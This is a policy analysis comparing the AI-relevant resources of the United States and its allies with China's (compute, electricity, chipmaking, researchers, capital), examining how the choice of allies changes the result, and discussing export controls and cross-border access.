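America's allies build few of the best AI models, but their factories make nearly all the chips those models run on. Allies add much more to some inputs than to others, so each input needs its own comparison. The table's last column gives the break-even usable share, which is the fraction of the other allies' input that the United States would need to be able to use to match China.

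| Measure | United States | Allied list | China | Break-even usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | about 82% | about 10% | none needed |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $286 billion | about $317 billion | $12 billion | none needed |
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 4,520 TWh | about 10,700 TWh | 10,578 TWh | 98% |
| Manufacturing, share of world output | about 17% | about 50% | about 33% | 48% |
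| NeurIPS authorships, 2025, by workplace | 9,058 | at least 13,344 | 12,046 | 70% or less |
| Machine learning papers, 2019 to 2023 | 14.8% | at least 41.8% | 32.0% | 64% or less |
| The same, top 10% by citations | 15.4% | at least 31.7% | 36.5% | roughly 80 to 130% |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | about 25% | 74.2% | out of reach |
| Capacity for processors below 10 nanometres, 2022 | about 0% | about 100% | about 0% | any |
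| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | about 58 | 30 | none needed |

The manufacturing figures for China and the group come from Campbell and Doshi, whose group includes India and Mexico but not Britain or Taiwan. The American figure of 17% is a rounded estimate. Data centres need manufactured goods such as transformers, turbines and cooling equipment, though manufacturing is not one of the six AI inputs. The rows do not combine into an overall score.

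### Where allies change the order

The United States leads in compute and capital on its own, and the other allies add little to either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one American site, the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

American owners hold far more compute than Chinese owners, whether it is measured by computing speed or by electrical power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share at around 11% by power. That is about twice its share by computing speed, probably because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

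The United States is behind China in electricity, manufacturing, researchers and papers, while the allied group is level or ahead. The group leads by about 1.5 to 1 in manufacturing, 1.3 to 1 in machine learning papers, 1.1 to 1 in NeurIPS authorships and 1.01 to 1 in electricity. But the break-even column shows that the United States would need 98% of its allies' electricity to match China, and nearly all of that electricity already goes to homes and factories in those countries.

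Papers need no sharing arrangement, but Chinese laboratories can read them too, so the lead in papers gives the group little exclusive advantage.

Even together, the United States and its allies trail China in AI patents and in researchers counted by where they earned their first degree. The data are too uncertain to show who leads in highly cited papers. The United States leads in leading-edge chips only because of factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

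CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling an audience in Paris in February 2025 that the United States has "all components across the full AI stack". His examples were chip design, algorithms and applications, where American companies do lead. He left out fabrication, where American companies had 3% of the contract market in early 2026. He also promised that the most powerful AI systems would run on chips designed and manufactured in America, which was a goal rather than a description of the existing supply chain.

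### Carnegie's comparison

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use two charts to argue for counting allies. The first covers electricity generation in 2024. It includes the American allies among the world's 50 largest generators, plus India, which is not a treaty ally. In the text, they name Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom as the major allies. They conclude that, with India included, the group generates far more electricity than China and nearly three times America's own output.

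The size threshold loses little, because small countries generate so little electricity. New Zealand's 45 TWh is 0.4% of the allied total. The 2025 figures broadly support the conclusion, but they also show how much of the lead depends on India:

United States and the six named allies: about 10,190 TWh, or 96% of China's total

The same group with India: about 12,270 TWh, or 116% of China's total

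The second figure is 2.7 times American generation, which fits the Carnegie chart. Judging by growth in demand, the group without India was probably almost level with China in 2024 and about 4% behind a year later.

Carbon Brief, citing Energy Institute data, reports that China generates more electricity than the United States, the EU and India combined. Those three generated about 9,390 TWh in 2025 and would need the output of both Japan and Canada, or an equivalent amount from other allies, to overtake China.

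The second Carnegie chart covers a wider range of resources. It plots China and the American allies separately, each as a percentage above or below the United States:

difference = (the country's or group's amount − the American amount) ÷ the American amount × 100

The allies' bar does not include America's own resources, so a reader can easily misjudge the result. With the 2025 electricity figures, China would be at +134% and the other countries on the allied list at +36%. If the United States is set at 100, it and its allies together have 236 (100 plus 136), just above China's 234. The combined group leads whenever the allies' bar is less than 100 points below China's.

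The chart draws on six datasets: Ember for electricity, the World Bank for manufacturing, the Paulson Institute for AI researchers, GlobalSWF for sovereign wealth funds, CompaniesMarketCap for chip companies, and the American finance industry body SIFMA for stock markets. According to a note under the chart, allies are "generally" treaty allies, and the exact countries and method depend on the dataset, so the bars may not all describe the same group. Taiwan's inclusion matters most, because a strict treaty rule would exclude TSMC.

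Some of the datasets are also weak measures of what AI developers need. Measuring chip strength by companies' stock market value counts Nvidia's profits as American even though TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. This makes America look strong in chips without its allies, when it depends on them almost completely for factory capacity. Sovereign wealth funds hold government savings, but private companies pay for most AI infrastructure. The Paulson Institute's second tracker dates from before China overtook the United States as a workplace for elite researchers, so it understates how much allied researchers now matter.

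### What the loss of one member would cost

Marginal contribution, the amount by which the group's total falls when one member leaves, measures how much the group depends on that member. For an additive input, it equals what the member holds. If Japan left, the group would lose only Japan's own 1,030 TWh of electricity, or 9.6% of the total, because power stations in Canada and France would generate as much as before.

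When a country that controls a chokepoint leaves the group, the other members also lose the use of what they have. Suppose one country designs chips, a second makes the tools and a third runs the factories. Together they produce 90 units of chips, but they produce none if any one of them leaves. Each country's marginal contribution is therefore 90. These contributions add up to 270, three times the group's output, so they cannot be treated as shares of it.

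The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the credit in 1953. Imagine the members joining one at a time, and credit each with whatever output its arrival adds. Then repeat this for every possible order of joining and take the average. For a group of n members:

Shapley value of a member = (1 ÷ n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of (output just after it joins − output just before it joins)

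Three countries can join in 3! = 6 orders. Output is zero until the last one joins, so that country gets all the credit.

| Order of joining | Design adds | Tools add | Fabrication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, tools, fabrication | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Design, fabrication, tools | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Tools, design, fabrication | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Tools, fabrication, design | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Fabrication, design, tools | 0 | 90 | 0 |
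| Fabrication, tools, design | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each country comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets credit for a third of the output, regardless of how much it charges or how many people it employs. If the three instead held 60, 20 and 10 units of electricity, each would add its own amount in any order, and their Shapley values would be 60, 20 and 10.

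In real chip production, more than one country can perform the same step. In 2022, Taiwan had 69% of capacity below 10 nanometres and South Korea had 31%. Suppose a group has one designer, one toolmaker and these two manufacturers, and its total output is 100 units. Taiwan's 69 units need the designer, the toolmaker and Taiwan, so each is credited with a third, or 23. South Korea's 31 units are split the same way, so the designer, the toolmaker and South Korea are each credited with about 10.3.

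| Member | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | 100 | 33.3 |
| Toolmaker | 100 | 33.3 |
| Taiwanese factories | 69 | 23.0 |
| South Korean factories | 31 | 10.3 |

The calculation assumes that neither manufacturer has spare capacity. If South Korea could replace all of Taiwan's output, Taiwan's marginal contribution would be zero even if it made most of the chips. A member's importance therefore depends on both how much it makes and how quickly others could replace that output.

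The example also describes the long run, because factories that lost their toolmaker could keep using their existing machines for a while. A group that lost its most advanced factories could still make older chips, so its output would not fall to zero.

The American share of the group's strength in chips depends heavily on the method used to measure it. By value added, the United States accounts for 38 of the 84 percentage points that it and its main chipmaking allies held in 2022, or 45%. If it were only the designer in the example, its Shapley value would be a third, but its marginal contribution would be all of the group's strength, as would the toolmaker's. Marginal contribution is the relevant measure for a government worried about losing a partner.

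Losing Taiwan's factories would badly damage the allied group's production without giving China the lead. Epoch AI modeled a shock to Taiwan and a split between the U.S. and Chinese economies, tracing chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others. It estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption of the chip supply as the United States. The United States would also keep the chips it had already installed.

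### Which ally matters depends on what is scarce

More of one input increases the group's computing power only if a shortage of that input is limiting it. According to CNAS (2026), chip production had begun to limit the growth of AI computing in 2026, since new factories take years to build. In that case, more hydroelectric power from Canada or more money from Norway's pension fund would add almost nothing in the short run, while more chips from Taiwan would add a good deal.

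But Microsoft's chief executive has said that power was a bigger problem for his company than chips. If so, more electricity from Canada would add a lot, while more chips would sit in warehouses. Which shortage matters more may depend on the company and the month. An estimate of what an ally adds can therefore go out of date even if the ally's resources stay the same.

The part that limits production can also differ from chip to chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that two AI processors can need very different amounts of high-bandwidth memory, packaging and advanced processor capacity. A count of finished chips doesn't show these differences. If designers move to chips with more memory, South Korea becomes more important to the group even if the number of chips stays the same.

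Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that countries hosting AI data centres could gain something like the influence oil exporters have. They think a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. Their argument is most plausible when compute is scarce everywhere, as it was in 2026. But compute is mostly additive, so customers who lost 5% of it could move their most important work to the remaining 95%. A country with 5% of compute therefore has much less leverage than one with the only factory for an essential part.

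### Is the competitor a country or a group?

Most writers who count allies as part of American strength believe that the United States cannot sustain its position alone. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect customers abroad to want data centres nearby, because self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation need fast responses, and many countries have privacy laws that keep some data within their borders. They also point to proposals to block new data centres in the United States, even in states that have welcomed them, such as Virginia and Georgia. They argue that if Washington does not lead a coalition, it will have to compete with China alone while other countries make their own arrangements with Beijing.

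The United States' share of new compute was still rising in the first half of 2026, so the figures do not yet show it running out of room to build. American companies have so far built mostly at home, though limits on electricity and public tolerance may eventually push more construction abroad.

In *AI Geoeconomics*, Collins and Bronk (2025) base their case for allied electricity and data centres more on security. They argue that power over information requires secure physical infrastructure as well as software. They open with Simeon Gilding, a former Australian intelligence official, who recalls asking what his agency could do if it could give orders to a supplier of 5G equipment. His team concluded that it could do a great deal and plausibly deny it. By this reasoning, a data centre in an allied country is worth more to the United States than an equally large one in a country whose government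 or equipment suppliers it distrusts. The totals in the table don't reflect that difference.

Those who prefer to compare countries start from the best AI models. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the competition as "fundamentally a two-country race". It rates the United States and China on seven dimensions, from hardware and finance to military use, based on its authors' qualitative judgments. It finds that the United States leads overall, but that its lead is narrower and more fragile than many people assume.

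The table's figures on models support this view. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. The rest of the world's share is very small even though the chart divides a model's compute equally when it belongs to several countries, which means Britain can receive credit for models linked to Google DeepMind.

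Chip ownership is also heavily American. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together own less AI compute than any one of the top American cloud companies. However, Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, and data centre developers or outside investors may own part of what it lists under a technology company. A foreign investor could therefore have a stake in chips that count as American, though this affects who receives the profits more than who decides how to use the chips.

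The evidence on who makes decisions, which the table does not measure, is mixed. American export rules can prevent a Japanese data centre from serving Chinese customers, which gives Washington some control over equipment it does not own. But ASML needs export licences from the Dutch government, and TSMC decides which customers get scarce factory capacity. The United States makes more of the important decisions than any ally, but it cannot make all of them alone.

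Many allies are also suppliers and customers. According to an Allianz Trade report covered in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, the United States has tripled its purchases of advanced AI-related products since 2023. Taiwan's exports of such products were 62% higher in the first two months of 2026 than a year earlier, and South Korea's were 105% higher. These are commercial sales, not contributions to a common effort. But a supplier can still be indispensable, as the three-country example shows.

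Comparing only what the United States and China can each make for themselves misrepresents their access to chips. By that measure, the two were tied at about zero in the most advanced processors in 2022. JPMorganChase calls hardware the clearest American advantage but lists supply-chain exposure as a limit on it. The same factory in Taiwan can correctly be counted as a strength in an allied total and a weakness in a national one, because the United States can use its output now but could lose it.

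Treating allies only as customers has a similar problem, because allies that help relieve American shortages are also contributing an input. Even CNAS, which wanted most partners to receive only computing power below the frontier, recommended enlisting Britain and Australia as trusted partners at the frontier, partly to relieve bottlenecks in America.

The allied group looks much weaker without the United States. The remaining countries host roughly as much AI compute as China and attract two and a half times as much private investment in AI companies, but they generate only 58% as much electricity and produced about eight notable models in 2025, compared with China's 30. They would also lose most of the companies that design the chips their factories make. The allies therefore depend on the United States at least as much as it depends on them.

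For advanced chips, the United States and its allies together are the better unit to compare with China, since no member of the group could produce them alone at the present scale. For models and the ownership of computing power, the United States is the better unit, because American companies control most of both and adding allies changes little. Neither unit fits electricity well. Norway cannot send its surplus power to Texas, but Microsoft can install chips in Norway and use the power there, which creates computing power that counts as Norwegian by location and American by owner.

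## How the result depends on which states are counted

The countries on the allied list together generate about 1% more electricity than China. Taiwan generates more than that difference, so leaving it out would put China ahead. Writers define allies as countries that have a defence treaty with the United States, a democratic government, or a technology agreement with the United States, and each rule gives a different group of countries.

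### Three tests of membership

The easiest criterion to check is a defense treaty with the United States. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia have one, while Taiwan, India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states do not. This criterion also includes Turkey, the Philippines and Thailand, which rarely appear in papers about AI alliances. New Zealand is a borderline case because in 1986 the United States suspended its obligation to defend the country.

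Much of the recent writing, including the Carnegie and Anthropic papers, is about democracies rather than treaty allies. People usually cite ratings from two organisations. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg collects judgments from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts and sorts countries into four types. Electoral democracies have free and fair elections, and liberal democracies also have working checks on the government. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair, and closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for chief executive. Freedom House, an American non-profit, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, then labels it Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

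Of the 36 members of the allied list, all except Hungary pass both tests, if passing requires a rating of at least electoral democracy from V-Dem and Free from Freedom House. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes Hungary as an electoral autocracy, and Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* gives it 65 points and rates it Partly Free. Both ratings predate the new government that took office in May 2026. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, judges that it is working with conviction to undo years of illiberalism and corruption, so Hungary may pass before long.

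The United States still qualifies, but by a smaller margin than it used to. Nord and colleagues downgraded it from a liberal to an electoral democracy, the first time in more than 50 years that it has not held the higher rating. Their score for the legislature's checks on the president fell by a third in 2025, while their scores for elections remained stable. Freedom House lowered the country's score by three points to 81, tied for the largest fall among the 88 countries it rates Free. Counting only liberal democracies would exclude the United States, Britain and Canada, although V-Dem marks all three as close to the threshold.

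The third test gives a list that has grown quickly. Pax Silica, the supply-chain pact, began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 by August 2026, according to a timeline from the think tank ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The newer members are India, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Finland, Norway, Greece, Portugal, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and six Latin American states. Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described India's signature in February as a sign of improving relations after a turbulent year. The EU signed separately in June (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)), which brings in France and the remaining members indirectly. Canada and Taiwan have taken part only as observers.

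The declaration is not binding, so a government commits to little by signing it. In November only ten partners, including India and the United States, signed another declaration that treats protecting AI supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

Pax Silica is also a biased test. An analyst at the National University of Singapore told Fortune (2025) that Japan and South Korea were founding members because of their chip factories, and Australia because of its minerals. If Washington picks partners for the inputs they hold, a list of its partners will look rich in those inputs.

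| | Defence treaty | V-Dem type, 2025 | Freedom House score | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | n/a | Electoral democracy | 81, Free | Signed |
| Canada | Yes | Electoral democracy | 97, Free | Observer |
| Taiwan | No | Liberal democracy | 93, Free | Observer |
| Hungary | Yes | Electoral autocracy | 65, Partly Free | Through the EU |
| Turkey | Yes | Electoral autocracy | 32, Not Free | No |
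| Philippines | Yes | Electoral autocracy | 58, Partly Free | Signed |
| Israel | No | Electoral democracy | 73, Free | Signed |
| India | No | Electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free | Signed |
| Singapore | No | Electoral autocracy | 48, Partly Free | Signed |
| Malaysia | No | Electoral democracy | 53, Partly Free | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free | Signed |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free | No |
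| China | n/a | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free | No |

V-Dem classes seven of the 25 signatories as autocracies: India, Singapore, the Philippines, Kazakhstan, El Salvador, Qatar and the UAE. "Democracies" and "American partners" are therefore different groups, and a total for one is not evidence about the other. Ratings also differ by source. V-Dem classes Malaysia as a democracy and India as an autocracy, but Freedom House scores India nine points higher than Malaysia.

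The Carnegie paper argues for a coalition of democracies, but in its financial model the two most attractive countries for a data centre are the United States and the UAE, which is not a democracy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months to start operating in the UAE and 24 in the United States, not counting any delay from the war with Iran.

### Without Taiwan

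Taiwan easily passes the democracy test but fails the other two. Leaving it out changes the group's share of chip production more than any other choice of members. The group would keep only South Korea's 31% of the world's capacity below 10 nanometres, or 8% on the older estimate. It would still lead China, which had almost none by either estimate.

The remaining capacity is also a poor substitute. Engineers lay out a chip for one manufacturer's process, so Nvidia would have to redesign its processors before Samsung could make them.

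The group's margin over China is thinner on broader measures of chipmaking. Taiwan has 78% of contract fabrication revenue, and without it the group's share falls from 11 times China's to about 1.3 times. In outsourced packaging and testing, leaving out Taiwan puts China ahead, with 29% to the group's 17%. These shares are assigned by company headquarters, so leaving out Taiwan also leaves out TSMC's factories in Arizona and Japan, which a count by factory location would include.

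The lead in electricity generation also passes to China if Taiwan is excluded, because the remaining group generates 98% as much. Using the treaty rule only to remove countries also excludes Austria, Ireland, Cyprus and Malta, which lowers the figure to about 97%. But applying the rule evenly also requires adding Turkey, the Philippines and Thailand, which together generate very roughly 675 TWh and put the group about 4% ahead.

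### With India

Adding India raises the allied list's electricity lead over China from 1% to 21%. No other country outside the list would add as much.

India adds far less to the count of elite researchers. In MacroPolo's 2022 tracker, about 5% of them had first degrees from India, and only about a fifth of that group worked there. Including India therefore adds about five percentage points by first degree, too few to match China's 57%, and about one point by workplace. Most of the elite researchers with Indian first degrees are already in the workplace count because they moved to the United States and other allied countries. India's chip designers are also partly counted already, since many of them work for American companies.

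India matters more as a potential site for computing power than as a current one. It ranks fifth of the ten countries in the Carnegie model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that it would rise to second if its projects took a year less.

The choice of method also matters more for India than for any other candidate, because adding India halves the group's strength on the merged version of Beckley's score.

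### With the Gulf states

A widely copied chart from Voronoi (2025), a website for data graphics, ranks the UAE second in the world in AI computing power, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents. It lists 39.6 million for the United States and 400,000 for China. If those figures described working hardware, adding the UAE would increase the American total by more than half.

These figures cannot describe working hardware. The chart lists about 188,000 chips for the UAE, so each would have to be as fast as 122 H100s to reach the country's listed computing power. Nvidia's B200 is about as fast as 2.5 H100s. The UAE's figure alone is higher than the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk gives for the whole world. South Korea is fourth on the chart with 5.1 million H100-equivalents, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI cluster operating there in June 2026.

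The most likely explanation is that the chart counts planned sites at their full size, although Voronoi presents the numbers as existing capacity. The accompanying text also converts 79 million H100-equivalents into 79 exaflops, which is about a thousand times too low.

The Gulf's plans are large. CNAS lists a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, a deal to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and more than $80 billion of AI investments between Saudi and American companies. At the density of OpenAI's data centres, about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the Abu Dhabi campus would hold 4.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 2.6 times ChinaTalk's estimate for everything inside China, but only a fifth of the figure on the chart.

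Operating capacity is much smaller. If the chart's chip counts are right, and all 242,000 chips in the UAE and Saudi Arabia are B200s and are running, they would come to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world total. This estimate is probably too high, since the counts may include planned chips.

Epoch AI's data give a firmer upper limit on how much adding countries could change the result. Countries outside China and the allied list account for only about 8% of the compute acquired since 2022, so adding all of them, including the Gulf states, India and Singapore, could raise the group's lead over China only from 8.2:1 to 9:1.

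The Gulf has more to offer in capital. The state funds of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia manage roughly $2.5 trillion, somewhat more than Norway's fund. But the United States already leads China in AI investment without them, and the American figures already include some Gulf money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, is a founding partner in Stargate alongside SoftBank. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund owns most of GlobalFoundries, which counts as an American chip manufacturer. Even if companies spent all $80 billion of the Saudi deals in one year, that would be only a tenth of American data centre spending in 2026.

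Counting the Gulf states on the American side also assumes a loyalty that they have avoided declaring. China is the largest buyer of Saudi oil, and Huawei runs cloud data centres in Riyadh. The UAE belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. G42, the Abu Dhabi company building the five-gigawatt campus, moved away from Chinese equipment and investments before Microsoft put $1.5 billion into it in 2024. CNAS recommends safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute, which would seem unnecessary if their chips simply counted as American strength.

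Gulf data centres are also physically exposed, and Iranian strikes hit some of them in March 2026 during the war with Iran. If the war delayed projects in the UAE by a year and a half, the country would fall to fourth in the Carnegie ranking. A count by location gives a chip in Abu Dhabi the same weight as one in Texas, despite this risk.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Adding a host country can raise the allied total without giving allied developers any more compute. Malaysia is the clearest case, because Chinese companies rent much of the capacity there. If Malaysia hosted 500,000 H100-equivalents and Chinese companies rented all of them, adding it to the allied list would raise the group's lead by location from 8.2:1 to about 8.5:1. The group would gain nothing if compute were counted by user instead.

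Singapore raises a different problem, since companies often buy chips there that they use elsewhere. It accounted for 18% of Nvidia's sales by billing address in the 2025 financial year, but less than 2% of shipments.

Using V-Dem's categories as the membership test would admit Malaysia and exclude Singapore, while using Pax Silica membership would do the reverse. US policy is also inconsistent. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, but eleven months later the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going there.

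### China's partners

A fair comparison would also count China's partners. Counting only treaty allies would add almost nothing, because China's only defence treaty is with North Korea. A looser test would add Russia, which generates around 1,200 TWh of electricity a year. China and Russia together generate about 10% more than the allied list, but about 8% less than the allied list with India. Adding Iran, Pakistan, Belarus and North Korea to China's side would reduce its shortfall against the list with India to roughly 3%, which is within the error of the estimates.

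Some countries could be counted on both sides. India belongs to BRICS and to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by China and Russia. Kazakhstan and Singapore have signed Pax Silica and joined its Chinese-led counterpart, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, despite the State Department's warning against belonging to both. If a country counts as an American partner because it signed a non-binding declaration, then a country that belongs to these groups should count as a Chinese partner. Moving India from one side to the other would change the electricity gap by twice India's output, or nearly 4,200 TWh.

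Russia would add little to China's side besides energy. Western sanctions keep Russia from buying advanced chips openly, and it has no chip factory close to the leading edge. Even if China's side received the entire 8% of compute that is outside both China and the allied list, the allies would lead by 82% to 18%, or 4.6 to 1.

### Which results hold under every list

On four measures, either the United States or China has more than half of the world total, so it would still lead if every other country were counted with the other side. The United States alone has 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 and produced 50 of the 95 notable models of 2025. China has 74% of new AI patents, and 57% of elite researchers earned their first degree there.

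Two more results hold under all the lists considered here, though by smaller margins. The United States and its allies are ahead in leading-edge fabrication with or without Taiwan, provided that South Korea is counted among the allies. They also have more elite researchers, counted by workplace. Their margin at NeurIPS was about 1,300 authorships, and the largest allied contributor, South Korea, supplied 1,120, so they would still lead without any one ally. Russia would need to supply more than about 1,300 authorships, which is more than South Korea does, to put China's side ahead.

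The next table gives the allied total divided by China's. A figure below 1 means China's side leads. The last two rows add Russia to China's side.

| Members counted | Electricity | AI compute, by location | Contract fabrication | Outsourced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied list | 1.01 | 8.2 | 11 | 2.4 |
| Allied list without Taiwan | 0.98 | about 8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Allied list with India | 1.21 | 8.2 to 9 | 11 | 2.4 |
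| Wide list | 1.28 | 8.2 to 9 | 11 | 2.4 |
| Allied list against China and Russia | 0.91 | at least 4.6 | 11 | 2.4 |
| Wide list against China and Russia | 1.15 | at least 4.6 | 11 | 2.4 |

The choice of members matters most for electricity, where India matters more than all the other candidates together. Without India, the countries on the wide list would generate about 9% more electricity than China, but less than China and Russia combined. In packaging, Taiwan is the only member that changes the ranking. The Gulf states do not change it for any input in the table, although they attract far more attention than their operating capacity justifies.

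## Why inputs cannot simply be pooled across allied borders

Adding a country to the list of allies raises the allied total even if no other member can use its inputs. How much they can use depends on contracts, laws and distance, and governments can change the laws at short notice.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. To be sure of complying, Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers, including Americans. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable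 5 export restrictions*).

The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but under the order British researchers had no more right to use the model than Chinese ones. Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, believed that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

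Models increasingly do some of researchers' work, though they are not one of the six inputs. The discounted sum multiplies each ally's input by the share that others can use, and for these two models that share fell to zero in one evening. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic did not separate its customers by nationality.

Such an order is hard to apply to only some users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company may be exporting a controlled model if a foreign employee or contractor uses it, even indirectly, or if the company's software sends requests to it automatically. A New York bank with one Canadian programmer could therefore have a compliance problem without sending anything abroad.

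### Compute under contract and licence

Companies own most AI chips and share them by renting them out. OpenAI gets nearly all its compute this way. But once a customer reserves a chip, nobody else can use it, whatever country the chip is in. The 15,000 Nvidia chips that Tencent rents in Japan are unavailable to Japanese developers while Tencent is using them. Chinese companies' contracts in Southeast Asia run for five to seven years, so a government that wanted those chips in an emergency would have to break the contracts or buy them out.

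American export rules also treat companies from partner countries differently from American ones. The November 2026 rule on remote access exempts companies based in the United States, so a Japanese company that wants to build a data centre in Singapore needs a licence that its American competitor may not need. Washington has some reason for caution. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

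The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have divided the allies by sorting countries into tiers for chip exports. It would have left 17 of the 27 EU members, including Poland, out of the most trusted tier. Those 17 are almost half of the 36 countries on the allied list. After protests from companies and allies, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it repealed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

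Privacy law is another obstacle. The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries that protect it less well, and its highest court struck down two agreements on transfers to the United States, one in 2015 and the other in 2020. A third took effect in 2023. A Munich hospital cannot simply send patient records to a Texas data center with spare chips, but these laws matter much less for training a model on public text.

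### Tools that allies sell to China

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan make nearly all advanced chipmaking tools, and each decides separately what its companies may sell to China. According to TrendForce, the United States restricts exports of equipment for advanced processors and memory and is stricter with certain Chinese companies and factories. The Netherlands bans exports of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China and requires licences for the more advanced models of an older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japan has controlled exports of 23 categories of equipment since July 2023.

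The rules also differ on repairs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the American toolmakers KLA, Lam and Applied Materials may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, so they can maintain machines that their governments might no longer let them sell.

These sales expose a gap in the discounted sum, which counts what an ally adds to the group but not what it adds to the rival. If v is the fraction of an ally's input x that goes to the rival, the ally changes the gap between the two sides by

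(u − v) × x

China bought 30% of the world's new chipmaking equipment in the first quarter of 2026. If Chinese toolmakers supplied 4 percentage points of that, foreign toolmakers supplied the other 26 and held 96% of the world market, so about 27% of their sales went to China. If the allied group bought all the rest, its share (u) would be 0.73 and China's (v) would be 0.27, and every 100 units of foreign tools would widen the group's lead by only 46 units. This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit to China, because export controls keep the best machines out of these sales.

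American lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to put ASML and Tokyo Electron under the same restrictions as their American competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026). The original version would have banned all sales of DUV lithography machines to China and named five Chinese chip companies for special restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The sponsors cut the bill back after allies and American technology companies objected. But Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that a later version still restricted sales of ASML's immersion machines to all of China.

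The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls. If they do not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Supporters in Congress have tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which would make it more likely to pass.

Stanciuc (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. Eight days later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies. If the bill becomes law, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely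 unwise" (People's Daily Online, 2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*). Much of this coverage comes from Chinese state media, which have an interest in publicising quarrels between allies, but the Dutch objections are public and consistent.

The two governments disagree about who should bear the cost. China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024, so tighter controls would cost the Netherlands a lot, while all the allies would share the benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances predicts that a country in this position will do less than its allies want. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* adds that the Dutch and Japanese governments have already restricted their toolmakers considerably, often discreetly, while trying to limit Chinese retaliation.

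South Korea has a different problem because some of its memory capacity is in China. Samsung and SK Hynix make ordinary memory there and need American permission to send advanced tools to those plants. This capacity is Korean when counted by company, but Beijing could close the plants and Washington could stop them from modernising.

### Researchers and money

Researchers can help another country without moving there. Google DeepMind's staff in London work for an American company, and anyone can use a published method. But foreign researchers usually need a visa to join a laboratory in California, and those on classified projects need a security clearance, which the United States normally gives only to its own citizens. A Canadian professor at MIT counts toward America's total of researchers but could not easily join a classified government AI project.

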